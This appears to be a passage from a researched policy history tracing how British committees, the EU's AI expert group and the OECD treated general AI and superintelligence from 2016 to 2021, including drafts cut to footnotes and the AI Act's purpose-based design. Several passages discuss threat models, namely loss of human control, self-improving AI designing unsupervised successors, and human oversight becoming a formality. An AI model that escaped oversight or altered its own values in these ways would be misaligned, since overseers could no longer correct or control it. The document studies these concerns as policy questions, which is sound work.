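GO-Science did look further ahead on jobs. It quoted a Deloitte estimate that automation would affect 35% of UK jobs over the next 10 to 20 years, and an OECD estimate that only 10% were at risk. It seems to have been willing to include forecasts for the 2030s when they already existed and concerned a familiar area of policy. Forecasts of general AI for that period also existed, such as the survey of AI researchers that the White House had just quoted.

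One passage is relevant to general AI, though Walport did not present it that way. GO-Science expected that a person would always take part in government decisions made with AI, and saw that this would put the person in an awkward position. An official who never questions the AI's advice provides no oversight, but one who rejects it may look reckless if the decision turns out badly.

Overseeing machines gets harder as they improve. Suppose an official making a yes-or-no decision would be right 80 times in 100 alone, the machine would be right 95 times, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 23 cases out of 100, and the official will be right in only four of those. If the machine improves to 99 in 100, the official will be right in about one disagreement in 26. At that point a sensible official stops disagreeing, and oversight becomes a formality. People who worried about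 controlling superintelligence had a similar difficulty in mind, and GO-Science had found a mild form of it in ordinary administration.

GO-Science was reassuring about AlphaGo. It described AI as "an entirely different way of reaching conclusions", not a substitute for human intelligence, and suggested that machines might teach people new ways to think. As an example, it said that Lee Sedol had won every game since losing to AlphaGo, citing a tweet that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, posted seven weeks after the match. A short winning streak shows that a strong player can learn from a machine, but it is weak evidence of how long people will have something to add.

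Walport's paper also presented the Warnock review of fertility treatment and embryo research, which had made the public's moral views central to its work, as a model for governing AI. The government appointed Mary Warnock's committee in 1982, it reported in 1984, and the regulator it proposed began work in 1991. On that timetable, officials who wanted a similar body ready for general AI would have to start about nine years ahead, two or three times as far ahead as GO-Science was looking.

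### Walport on predicting technology

Walport discussed prediction more directly in a June 2017 GovInsider interview, *Britain's Science Chief on what we don't know about AI*. He said people expect too much of a new technology in the short term and "underpredict what will happen in the long term", meaning 10 or 20 years. His example was the internet, whose inventors he thought had not predicted its security problems.

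Walport's view is an argument against the three-to-five-year horizon of his own GO-Science paper. If he was right, people are too excited about that period, and the surprises come after it. He did not draw that conclusion in the interview. He advised governments to weigh benefits against risks, run small trials, and ask of any technology "how are you using it, for what purpose, in what context".

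That last question works well for a database or a chatbot but is much less useful for general AI, which by definition would have no particular purpose. Officials who consider only specific uses will never have reason to consider a machine that could do all of them.

Walport told GovInsider that governments should use AI as an adviser, because ministers must be able to explain their decisions and nobody at DeepMind could explain exactly how AlphaGo had won. He said AI was "not a substitute for humans" but was changing very fast. He was probably talking about the systems of 2017, and he was right about those.

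### The Commons committee's open question

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had said more about general AI in its report of 12 October 2016, published the same day as the White House report. The committee had opened its inquiry after the government could not summarise the evidence behind its AI policy. The MPs wrote that computers were getting better at translation but did not grasp what the words meant, which would take human-like general intelligence that did not yet exist. They noted a "continuing debate" about when such intelligence might arrive and whether it was possible at all, and then quoted the warning by Stephen Hawking and others against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction.

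The MPs gave no date and claimed no consensus, so they were more cautious than the White House on the same day. They had some contact with people who studied the question. They took Margaret Boden's phrase "specialised tricks" from her lecture *Human-level AI: Is it Looming or Illusory?* at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. One of the submissions they cited on general AI came from Huw Price, a philosopher who later directed a Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence.

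The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee gave a good reason to examine AI's effects early. It observed that because a technology's development is hard to predict, policymakers tend to examine its effects "too late in the day" to have much influence. One witness, Richard Moyes, complained that people often talk about technology as if nobody could alter its course. Scholars call the underlying problem the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are hard to foresee, but hard to change once those effects are clear. The MPs hoped that their own inquiry was "soon enough to be productive and late enough to be relevant".

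The MPs applied this lesson to driverless cars and the job market but not to general AI. They invited evidence on jobs, economic opportunities, research funding, and social, legal and ethical issues, and received 67 submissions. Their main recommendation was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to identify principles, advise the government and encourage public debate. The commission could have followed progress towards general AI, but the MPs did not give it that task in their summary. If nobody knows when a technology will arrive and governments usually notice too late, somebody should monitor progress towards it. The White House had proposed such monitoring, although it was much more confident that general AI was far off.

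### The House of Lords committee of 2018

In June 2017 the House of Lords appointed the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary committee of 13 members, to study the economic, ethical and social effects of AI. Its first question to the public was how AI was likely to develop over the next 5, 10 and 20 years. The committee received 223 written submissions, heard 57 witnesses, and published its report, *AI in the UK*, in April 2018.

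The committee defined general AI much as the White House had. It limited its report to narrow AI, unless it stated otherwise, because narrow AI was likely to affect people's lives most and there had been "little to no progress" on general AI. Its only cited source for the lack of progress was written evidence from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. The committee gave no date for general AI and did not report a range of answers to its question about 20 years.

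Wooldridge was well placed to judge the state of the field, and many of his colleagues would have agreed with him. But the committee presented "little to no progress" as a finding when it was an expert's impression, unsupported by any measure. Three researchers on kinds of intelligence had told committee members at Cambridge in November 2017 that there were no good ways to measure intelligence and no benchmarks for assessing projects like AlphaGo.

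The committee should have been more curious after visiting DeepMind in September 2017. Eight members heard that the company aimed to build the world's first general-purpose learning machine, which could adapt to any task. They watched a program learn the arcade game Breakout over hundreds of rounds until it could win faster than a person. DeepMind had already applied the same method to dozens of other Atari games. The committee's note of the visit records that AI was in its infancy and that "no one could fully comprehend the capabilities" of future systems. DeepMind also worried that governments might regulate too early, so it had reasons both to talk up its ambitions and to play down the danger.

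Other witnesses touched on timing when they complained about the press. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence reported that many AI researchers thought Hollywood and sensational reporting had given the public too dark a view of AI. Some added that talk of superintelligence drew attention to remote threats and away from more immediate ones. The committee cited the AI researcher Toby Walsh and the academic John Naughton for this. It presented their view in a chapter on public understanding as a reason to correct a misconception, so nobody had to say how remote the threats were.

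Many of the witnesses who wanted calmer coverage had a stake in it, because they feared a backlash like the one against genetically modified crops in the 1990s. Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič told the committee that scientists exaggerated what AI could do in order to win grants, and David Spiegelhalter, the president of the Royal Statistical Society, thought that researchers should do more to get accurate stories into the media. Researchers were accused of both exaggerating AI to funders and playing it down to the public, which is a good reason not to rely on their general impressions to settle when general AI would arrive.

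The evidence also included submissions from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom directed, and from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Sarah Dillon of the Leverhulme Centre told the visiting members that the real problem was systems that were incompetent, or whose values did not match society's closely enough, rather than malevolent machines. Many researchers who feared superintelligence would have agreed, because their main concern was a capable machine with slightly wrong goals.

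The history of AI made the committee more cautious about progress. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill, reviewing AI for a British research council, had doubted that anyone would build a general-purpose AI in the twentieth century, if ever. The committee commissioned a study of this history from Angélica Agredo Montealegre, a doctoral student at King's College London, who called Lighthill's assessments "arguably prescient". She noted that many in the field still thought a general-purpose system infeasible, and that old goals such as translation and speech recognition were only then producing concrete results.

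Lighthill was right about the twentieth century, but that is weak support for pessimism in 2018, because translation and speech recognition had just started to work after being out of reach for most of the intervening 45 years. The committee drew the more familiar lesson that AI goes through booms and busts and that the excitement of the time was unlikely to last indefinitely.

The committee concluded that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". It said it had discussed superintelligent machines but believed that the real risks and opportunities were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". It therefore proposed five ethical principles and advised the government to leave regulation to existing regulators for the time being and to invest in branches of AI other than deep learning. It also wanted a global summit to agree norms for developing AI, which people worried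 about superintelligence could have supported too.

Most of this advice was reasonable whatever one believed about general AI. Biased software and opaque decisions were already hurting people, and an official who ignored them to think about superintelligence would have been negligent. But the committee's argument was too weak to show that officials had to choose between the two concerns. The research it recommended on explainable AI would have helped with both.

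Ministers were more interested in growth. The introduction to the UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (June 2018) describes AI as an "exponential group of technologies" that could raise productivity. Ministers set out plans for investment, skills, data sharing and the use of AI to diagnose chronic diseases earlier by 2030. In reply to the committee's advice on public trust, they promised to work towards "a more constructive narrative around AI". They did not mention superintelligence in the introduction or in that reply, and they had little reason to after the committee's report had called it a distraction.

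When the Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligent AI in January 2026, the committee's chairman, Tim Clement-Jones, recalled that his committee had recommended the Warnock approach eight years earlier, and regretted that nobody had followed it (Clement-Jones, 2026, *Superintelligent AI*). Another member was now proposing the approach for superintelligence, though the committee had recommended it for a technology whose main risks it considered mundane.

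### The hearing of July 2018

Three months after the Lords reported, three speakers gave Parliament sharply different opinions at a hearing on AI and future generations. They were Ed Felten, who had co-chaired the White House subcommittee; Nick Bostrom; and Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath. Bryson spoke before Bostrom and posted her statement on her blog, with two corrections to his talk. Bostrom may have put his points more carefully than she reports them.

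Felten argued, as he had on his blog that January, that an intelligence explosion was very unlikely, and Bryson thanked him for making that clear. Her own argument was about how much computation search takes. To plan ahead, a machine has to compare possible sequences of actions, and the number of sequences is the number of options raised to the power of the number of steps. With 100 possible actions at each step, there are 10,000 two-step plans and a million three-step plans.

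Each extra step of foresight multiplies the work by 100, so it requires between six and seven doublings of computing power. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a machine that searches this way gains one step about every ten years. Bryson concluded that "omniscience is not a real threat" and that no single algorithm would solve all of AI.

Bostrom answered that AlphaGo had overcome this problem. Training had taught AlphaGo which moves were worth considering, so it did not have to examine every possible move. A machine that can compare 10,000 plans sees two steps ahead if it considers all 100 actions at each step, but between five and six steps ahead if it has learned to consider only the best five. Bryson replied that people designed chess and Go to be fun for people, so the same techniques might not work on problems that nobody designed. This was a fair doubt in 2018, because calculating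 the cost of search could not show how widely machines could learn good judgement.

Bostrom and Bryson also disagreed about how fast AI was progressing. Bostrom gave AlphaGo as an example of very fast, accelerating progress. Bryson said that both Felten and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had shown graphs in which performance at Go improved in a straight line. Anyone, she said, could have predicted to within a few months when a program would beat the best people. She thought people were surprised because they ignored the steady progress until it reached the human level.

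If she was right about the graphs, governments have a reason to watch progress closely. It looked harmless for years because the programs were still losing, but an official with a chart would have known roughly when that would end, without waiting for a dramatic event. The argument applies only to abilities with a measure like chess and Go ratings, and the Lords had heard that intelligence in general had no such measure.

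Bryson disagreed with Felten more deeply than her thanks suggest. She told the hearing that no intelligence was more general than Bayes' law, the mathematical rule for updating a belief on new evidence, and that AI already surpassed natural intelligence in every way. On this view, a parliament need not ask when general AI will arrive, because it is not a future event. Few of the other advisers would have accepted that, since they wanted to know when a machine could do a person's work.

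Bryson agreed with Bostrom that machines were getting better at every individual thing people do, though often only slightly. Like Felten, she denied that anyone would combine those abilities in one system and give it an ape's motives, which is a prediction about what people will choose to build. DeepMind had told the Lords the year before that it was trying to build a single machine for any task, although not one with an ape's motives.

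Bryson also corrected Bostrom's claim that researchers had taken AI safety seriously for only about five years. She called it false, because engineers had worked on safe software for decades and her own doctoral work in the 1990s had been about engineering human-like AI systems. The two seem to have meant different things by safety. Engineers had long studied how to make a system do what its specification says, while the groups Bostrom had in mind studied what happens when a very capable system follows a wrong specification.

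Bryson told the hearing that AI was already producing existential threats, such as the break-up of the European Union and NATO, and that the law should keep people accountable so that society would not lose control. The panel gave MPs and peers no agreed answer on whether to prepare for superintelligence.

### The National AI Strategy of 2021

The government's next steps came mostly from its plans for industry. The University of Birmingham (2021) traces the national strategy to a 2017 review of how to grow the British AI industry and an early 2021 roadmap by the AI Council, an independent group advising the government. The Lords had checked progress on their recommendations. In the UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a minister accepted there was "no room for complacency" and noted that the roadmap echoed the committee's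 message.

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* appeared on 22 September 2021. Most of it concerns skills, investment, adoption and regulation. According to the law firm CMS, it reports that 33% of organisations had not adopted AI and did not plan to. Ministers were worried about too little AI, as Jason Furman had been in Washington five years earlier.

In the section of its 10-year National AI Strategy on safety and long-term development, the UK Government wrote that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning general AI whose goals do not match what people want, and the unforeseeable changes such AI would bring. In an earlier passage, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *UK's new 10-year National AI Strategy, released today*, the government conceded that general AI "may seem like a science fiction concept" but said that concern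 about it was not confined to the fringes of the field. The government would focus first on existing systems, but it also took the "firm stance" that it must watch the technology and take the possibility of general AI seriously.

The strategy did not say when general AI might arrive or how likely it was, but it treated the risk as serious, even if distant and uncertain. In 2018 the Lords had instead reasoned that because progress was slow, the real risks were mundane.

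The longer planning horizon may have made this easier. The strategy covered ten years, to 2031, while GO-Science had looked three to five years ahead. The White House's earliest date for general AI, 2030, fell within the strategy's period but far outside GO-Science's.

It is unclear who put the sentence there. People concerned with long-term risks have credited *Future Proof*, a 2021 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. That is plausible, but none of the strategy's 54 footnotes cites the report. They do cite Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, about machines whose goals differ from ours, and an article called *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. So the drafters had read at least some of the people JASON's scientists had considered uninformed. One commenter on the forum was impressed by the quality of the advice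 the government had "clearly received", but was guessing from the strategy itself.

Researchers on catastrophic risk had also been talking to Parliament for years. In 2017, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk briefed the Lords committee at Cambridge on malicious uses of AI. When the strategy came out, he and Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, issued a joint statement welcoming it. They were pleased with the commitments on monitoring, safety research and computing power for academics, and wanted them funded in the coming Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets.

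### What the government promised and did

The UK Government attached several commitments to its sentence about general AI:

- The Office for AI, the unit in charge of AI policy, would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term safety and risks accurately. This included finding out how much technical expertise the government had.
- The government would monitor progress in AI in a "more precise and timely" way.
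- Central government would work with the security services to treat both narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue.
- Officials would work with defence staff and leading researchers to learn how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks.

These were close to what the White House had recommended in 2016 but went further on catastrophic risk. The government also expected AI to become "more general" gradually, so officials could track its progress before any complete general AI existed.

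But none of these commitments had a deadline, a budget or a test of whether the government had kept it. The government did set a deadline of early 2022 for its white paper on regulating AI, but did not publish it until March 2023. The Ministry of Defence published its promised AI strategy in June 2022. The Office for AI seems to have published no assessment of long-term risks before 2023, although officials may have worked on one in private.

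In 2023, seven years after Walport's paper, GO-Science wrote about the risks of the most advanced AI. The UK Government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, part of that work, lists uncertainties that would shape the decade, including how well designers can make AI's behaviour match society's values.

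## The European Commission and the OECD, 2017 to 2021

British officials first left general AI out of their advice and then, in 2021, promised to take it seriously. In Brussels, people drafting official texts warned twice between 2016 and 2019 that machines might one day surpass people or escape human control. Both times, their colleagues cut the warning to a line or a footnote before the text was final. The AI law that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 classified systems by their purpose and had no category for a system that could do any job.

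### The European Parliament's robotics resolution

The first of the two texts came from the European Parliament, which cannot propose EU laws but can ask the Commission to do so. In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, drafted a resolution for the legal affairs committee on civil law rules for robots. In one of its recitals, the opening statements that give a resolution's reasons, she wrote that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". If people did not prepare, she wrote, they might lose control of their creation, and perhaps also of their destiny and survival as a species.

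Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017 by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The adopted recital stated only that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". It no longer included the earlier timeframe of a few decades, the warning of danger or the advice to prepare.

Delvaux's timescale of a few decades was close to the one the White House gave five months later, when it put general AI at least decades away. She saw this as a reason to prepare, while the White House concluded that little needed to change. The phrase that replaced hers, "in the long-term", was vaguer but no more careful, since it could mean twenty years or two hundred. Cutting the consequences mattered more, because the recital gave lawmakers no other reason to act.

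Members of the European Parliament were willing to look a long way ahead on other subjects. They asked the Commission for a law on legal questions foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years. They also asked it to consider creating an EU agency for robotics and AI and, "in the long run", giving the most sophisticated robots a legal status as electronic persons that could pay for the damage they cause. The proposal on legal status may have been kept, when the loss of human control was not, because a legal affairs committee knows how to deal with liability.

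### The European Group on Ethics and the Joint Research Centre

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies is the Commission's standing ethics advisory body. Its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems*, dated 9 March 2018, does not mention general AI, superintelligence or a date for either. The group's 15 members wrote about self-driving cars, weapons, trading software, call-centre bots and the scoring of citizens.

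The ethics group came close to discussing general AI several times. It mentioned that Google Brain, a research team at Google, was developing AI that "allegedly builds AI better and faster than humans can". AI that builds better AI is the first step of I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, but the group used the example to show that people could no longer understand how such systems worked. Google's software only searched for good designs for neural networks that did particular tasks, such as recognising images, and it did not improve itself.

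The group also wrote that DeepMind's AlphaZero had gone in four hours from complete ignorance of the rules of chess to world-champion level. DeepMind had given the program the rules, and it learned to play well by playing against itself. The mistake made AlphaZero look more general than it was, but the group drew no conclusion about general AI from the example.

The ethics group also praised the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 organised by the Future of Life Institute, as a leading initiative. The last five concern the longer term, and include a warning against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI and a call for strict control of systems that improve themselves. The group's own nine principles contain none of these five.

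The group wrote that autonomy is the capacity of persons to choose their own rules and goals, so only human beings can have it. No machine, "however advanced and sophisticated", can be autonomous in that sense or have the moral standing of a person. It concluded that people must keep meaningful control over decisions about people, and that managing people by machine would be unethical even where it was technically possible. This argument doesn't depend on a forecast, which made the question of timing less pressing for the group. It also contradicts any suggestion that a robot might one day be a person in more than a legal sense.

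The argument settles who ought to be in control. People who feared superintelligence mostly agreed, but worried about whether people could stay in control of a machine that outperformed them. A machine could take over decisions from people without having any moral standing. The group called for a precautionary approach and strict testing before release, which would help with both problems, but it did not discuss the harder one, keeping control.

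The group's members complained that debate on AI sometimes lacked an overview of the technologies likely to be developed "in the next decade", which left regulators with a blind spot. The group did not provide one.

The Joint Research Centre might have filled that gap with its survey *Artificial Intelligence: A European Perspective*, published in December 2018. The survey is organised like the departments of a government, with separate chapters on law, education, the economy, cybersecurity, data and energy. That arrangement suits a technology that arrives one application at a time. The survey described Europe's position as "not so much a question of winning or losing a race" as of adopting AI in a way that fitted European values. This view made the Commission calmer than Washington about competition, but gave it no more reason to ask how capable AI might become.

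### The expert group's definition

The Commission published its call for members of the High-Level Expert Group on AI on 9 March 2018, the same day the ethics group released its statement. A representative of the ethics group presented the statement at the experts' first meeting in June. According to Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, it was the first theoretical text the experts worked from. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer, coordinated the expert group for the Commission, so she knew its work firsthand but also had some interest in defending it.

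The High-Level Expert Group on AI published *A definition of AI* with the draft ethics guidelines on 18 December 2018, and a revised version in April 2019. In the revised version, the group defined general AI as a system that can perform most activities that humans can do, and said that all AI in use was narrow. The group also listed capabilities that were still missing, including common-sense reasoning, self-awareness and a machine's ability to define its own purpose.

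The last two items make general AI harder to reach than under the White House's definition, which required only that a machine match people at cognitive tasks. A machine might do that without being aware of itself and while pursuing only goals that people set. Someone who requires general AI to be self-aware will expect it to arrive later, or never, and may overlook a machine that does most of people's work without being self-aware.

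The experts also defined AI as systems "designed by humans". Read strictly, this would exclude a machine designed by another machine, which is what Good imagined. In the 2019 version, they addressed this with a note that people may use AI techniques to improve their designs. The note covers engineers using AI as a tool, but still not a machine designing another on its own.

### What the draft guidelines said about the long term

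The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) ends its chapter on rights and principles with five "critical concerns". Four were already practical matters in 2018: identifying people without their consent, AI that passes for human, the scoring of citizens, and lethal autonomous weapons. The fifth was "potential longer-term concerns", which the experts called "highly controversial". They warned that they had not agreed on any of the five.

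In the main text, the experts gave three examples of longer-term concerns, and they explained each in a footnote:

- **Artificial consciousness** would mean AI with subjective experience. The experts admitted that science had no widely accepted theory of consciousness, but warned that conscious machines might suffer in large numbers and might need rights. They noted that laboratories in France, the United States and Japan had declared that they were trying to build such machines.
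- **Artificial moral agents** would reach their own moral judgements and act on them. This could conflict with keeping people responsible for what happens.
- **Self-improving general AI** could design a more powerful successor to itself without supervision. Even if its designers had carefully built in human values, nothing would guarantee that the values survived the process.

The third concern resembles one that the White House's research planners raised in 2016. The expert group specified that this concern did not apply to existing systems, including those that learn from new experience and improve their own internal models.

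The experts wrote that all three "still seem to belong to the very distant future", but they gave no years or source and did not say who held this view. They called such concerns speculative "by their very nature" and said that the probability might be very low but the harm could in some cases be very high. They concluded that Europe should keep these possibilities in mind and invest in reducing the uncertainty about them.

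In its draft, an official European body started from almost the same premises as the White House's advisers, that general AI was distant and its danger speculative, but it asked for funding. Unlike the advisers, it weighed the small probability of harm against the size of that harm.

The passage had weaknesses that probably made it easier to attack. A footnote defines a "black swan" as an event so rare that nobody can calculate its probability scientifically. If long-term risks are black swans, the experts had no basis for suggesting that such risks were very unlikely. It was also odd to call general AI an "unknown unknown", since it had a name and several laboratories were openly trying to build it.

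Putting consciousness first did not help either. People can test whether a machine can do a person's work, but whether it can feel anything is one of the hardest questions in philosophy. A member who found conscious machines absurd could easily dismiss the whole subsection, including the part on general AI that did not depend on consciousness.

The draft's requirements for human oversight also show a trace of long-term thinking. The experts wrote that AI must keep behaving as intended when "feedback signals become sparser". Nick Bostrom's institute had suggested this research topic to the White House in 2016. The idea seems to have caused no controversy in a list of engineering requirements.

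### From a subsection to a footnote

The public had six weeks to comment, and more than 500 people and organisations did. According to Smuha, the comments conflicted most blatantly on general AI and artificial moral agents, and the group's 52 members were divided in the same way.

The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank, pressed the group on tone, saying that a negative document might put European students off careers in AI. It accepted that policymakers should respond to legitimate concerns, but said the guidelines should not "encourage alarmists to delay progress". Christiane Woopen, who chaired the European Group on Ethics, made the opposite complaint in a letter that Research Professional News (2019) reported in February. She warned that early work on AI ethics for the Commission seemed to treat technological mastery as an end in itself.

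Smuha writes that the argument about general AI lasted until the final hour of the last meeting before the group adopted the guidelines. The group delivered them in March 2019, and the Commission published them on 8 April. They still included a short paragraph on longer-term concerns, with the examples moved to a footnote.

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the examples appear | Main text, with a footnote explaining each | One footnote, which also lists superintelligence |
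| Timing | "The very distant future" | No date |
| Likelihood | Perhaps very low | Some members thought them possible long-term concerns, and many others thought them unrealistic |
| Recommended action | Invest in reducing the uncertainty | Assess the subject regularly |

The final text is in one respect more honest than the draft, because it reports a disagreement where the draft stated a shared forecast. But it is also vaguer, because "unrealistic" can mean that something is a century away, that it will never happen, or that it would not be dangerous if it did, and these views call for different policies. The final text also recommends regular assessments of a subject that most readers will find named only in small print, and it does not specify who should carry them out.

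Klöver and Fanta write in *No red lines* that the section "disappeared completely" apart from the footnote. That overstates the change, but their interviews with members are the most detailed account of how it happened. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, had helped write the passage on long-term risks. Klöver and Fanta report that two other academics, the AI ethics researcher Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. The article includes no reply from either of them.

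If the report is right, the threat would have had some force, because losing Floridi and Dignum would have embarrassed the group. Both had helped write AI4People, the project from which the experts had taken the five ethical principles in their draft. Floridi had already argued in the magazine *Aeon* in 2016 that true AI was logically possible but "utterly implausible", and that talk of it distracted people from the real problems of digital technology.

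Metzinger blamed industry for much of what was wrong with the guidelines. In slides for a talk he gave as the group finished its work, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and only four philosophers. He called the guidelines industry-dominated and "short-sighted", and listed general AI and artificial consciousness among the issues they had left unsolved.

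Metzinger's complaint fits the dispute over red lines much better than the dispute over general AI. He and Urs Bergmann, who worked for the online retailer Zalando, were asked to list things that nobody in Europe should ever do with AI. Metzinger and Ursula Pachl, of the European consumer organisation BEUC, both told Klöver and Fanta that industry members had pushed to remove the term "red lines". On general AI, Smuha says that the division often did not follow stakeholder groups. Klöver and Fanta's account supports her, since the two people they name in that dispute are academics. Jaan Tallinn, one of the members most likely to have worried about general AI, came from the technology business. He was an early Skype engineer and had co-founded CSER, the Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, which says that two of its researchers advised the expert group.

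Both sides expected a long wait for general AI, but they disagreed about whether an official document should cover such an improbable event. Metzinger conceded to Klöver and Fanta that the scenarios were very unlikely, but thought this was no reason to ignore them. Smuha adds that most members accepted the importance of assessing long-term risks in general, but they could not agree on whether general AI was one.

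There was a reasonable case for leaving out self-improving general AI, because the guidelines were voluntary advice for people who build and use AI. A bank's programmer checking a loan system for bias can do nothing about self-improving AI, and might take the rest of the document less seriously for including it. But the same programmer can do nothing about autonomous weapons either, and those stayed in the main text.

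The group's aim of consensus also made disputed passages hard to keep. If each member had a 5% chance of objecting to a passage strongly enough to threaten to leave, the chance of at least one such threat would be 54% in a group of 15, such as the European Group on Ethics, and 93% in a group of 52. Members who wanted the passage could make the same threat, so a footnote that mentions both opinions is roughly what one would expect when neither side can win. No member used the right to attach a dissenting opinion.

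Metzinger called the result "a compromise of which I am not proud" in *Der Tagesspiegel*, in a passage reprinted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He still thought it was the best document of its kind in the world. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, who had helped him prepare text that the group did not use, shared his disappointment. Haggstrom's *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) quotes Metzinger as saying that the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies "has been destroyed".

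The experts' premise that AI was domain-specific was also weakening while they argued. The group met on 14 February 2019 to discuss its revised draft, and OpenAI announced GPT-2 the same day. OpenAI had trained this network only to predict the next word of web pages, but it could also answer questions, summarise and translate, mostly badly. The final guidelines still described AI development as domain-specific.

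### From ethics guidelines to the AI Act

The Commission welcomed the guidelines on the day it published them. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that stakeholders liked their practical nature. Companies tried out the guidelines' checklist until December 2019. The Commission describes the final version, published in July 2020, as a self-assessment tool for developers and users. Someone assessing their own product has no reason to follow progress towards general AI, and nobody seems to have been responsible for the regular assessments that the guidelines had asked for.

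The expert group's second task was to advise governments. In its policy recommendations of June 2019, it went beyond voluntary ethics and, according to Smuha, asked the EU to consider binding duties for AI that could have a significant impact on human lives. These included keeping records that let others trace a decision, allowing audits, and checking systems before use. Meanwhile, Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days.

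The European Commission's White Paper on artificial intelligence, published on 19 February 2020, proposed strict rules only for high-risk AI. An application would normally have to meet two tests to count as high-risk. It had to belong to a sector where significant risks were likely, such as health care or transport, and be used in a way that made those risks likely. The Commission gave a hospital's appointment system as an example that met the first test but not the second, because a fault in it would not usually justify legislation.

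Both tests have the same weakness as Mark Walport's advice to ask what a technology is for. A general system can be used in every sector, so neither test gives a result until a company has built and sold the system.

Members of the expert group disliked the White Paper, though for other reasons. *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, an article in Tagesspiegel Background by two of the group's ethicists, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, reports "disappointment among many members". According to Peschl's summary, they complained that ethics was almost absent and that the Commission had no plans to train experts in it.

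In April 2021 the Commission turned the approach into a proposed regulation, the AI Act. It dropped the test by sector and kept the test by use. A system's supplier would state its "intended purpose". If that purpose was on a list, the system would count as high-risk, and the supplier would have to manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works, arrange human oversight and show that it complies before selling it. The list covered eight areas, including employment, education, policing and border control. The Commission could add uses later, but only within those areas. The proposal would ban a few uses, such as the scoring of citizens by public authorities. Most other AI would face no new duties, or only a duty to tell people they were dealing with a machine.

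The supplier of a system like GPT-3, which was already a year old, could have stated that its purpose was to generate text. That was not on the list of high-risk uses, so the supplier would have had almost no duties. A recruitment firm that used the model to build a tool for ranking job applicants would have been supplying a high-risk system. The firm would have had to document the data and test the behaviour of a network that another company had trained and kept private, though it was less able to do so than that company. Nobody would have had to check the model for dangers unconnected with a listed use.

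The EU has regulated toys, machines and medical devices by intended purpose for decades, and officials adapted this familiar method to AI. A belief that general AI was far away was not the main reason for their choice. The method applies rules to the uses that can hurt people, and the rules do not need rewriting every time engineers change their techniques. But it suited AI only as long as each system did one kind of job, and the Commission's advisers had been telling it since 2018 that AI systems were like this.

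The proposal's definition rests on a similar assumption, as it covered software that pursues "human-defined objectives". JASON's scientists in the United States had thought of general AI as a machine with long-term goals of its own, and a supplier might have argued that such a machine fell outside the law. In later negotiations, lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models. The Act they adopted in 2024 puts extra duties on providers of the most powerful models, judged mainly by the amount of computation used to train them.

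### The OECD's forecast and its principles

The phrase about human-defined objectives came from the OECD, whose experts had included it in their 2019 definition of AI. The OECD's staff had also commented on when general AI might arrive, a subject the Commission's final guidelines avoided.

The *OECD Digital Economy Outlook 2017* contrasted narrow AI with a hypothetical general AI that could carry learning from one kind of mental task to another, make judgements, invent, and cope with the unexpected. It reported that views on general AI varied widely and that experts wanted people to be realistic about time scales. It also reported that experts agreed that narrow AI would bring significant opportunities and risks, and that general AI, if it came, "perhaps sometime during the 21st century", would greatly amplify them.

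In June 2019, the OECD repeated the passage almost unchanged in *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, its main book on the subject, citing its own 2017 report. The forecast stayed the same despite two years of rapid progress in language and games. The US Congressional Research Service reused its "many decades" estimate in much the same way that year.

The forecast "sometime during the 21st century" was compatible with general AI arriving in 2030 or in 2099, and the "perhaps" allowed that it might never arrive. Unlike the White House's "at least decades", the forecast did not imply that governments had a minimum amount of time. The OECD's staff were also plainer than most advisers about the stakes, saying that general AI would magnify every other effect they were describing. But they spent the rest of the book on AI in transport, farming, finance, health, justice and other fields, and on policies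 for skills, data and privacy.

The OECD had used a more informative method. For *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* (2017), Stuart Elliott asked 11 computer scientists to judge which questions in the OECD's test of adults' reading, arithmetic and problem solving the computers of the day could answer. He then compared their judgments with workers' results on the same test. Only 13% of workers used these skills every day at a level clearly above that of computers.

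The experts judged whether some system could answer each question, and it could be a different system every time, so a high score would not show that any single machine was general. They also gave opinions without running the programs. Even so, officials could have repeated the exercise every few years with the same questions to track progress, which a forecast like "sometime during the 21st century" does not allow. The exercise concerned skills and jobs, and *Artificial Intelligence in Society* did not use it as evidence about general AI.

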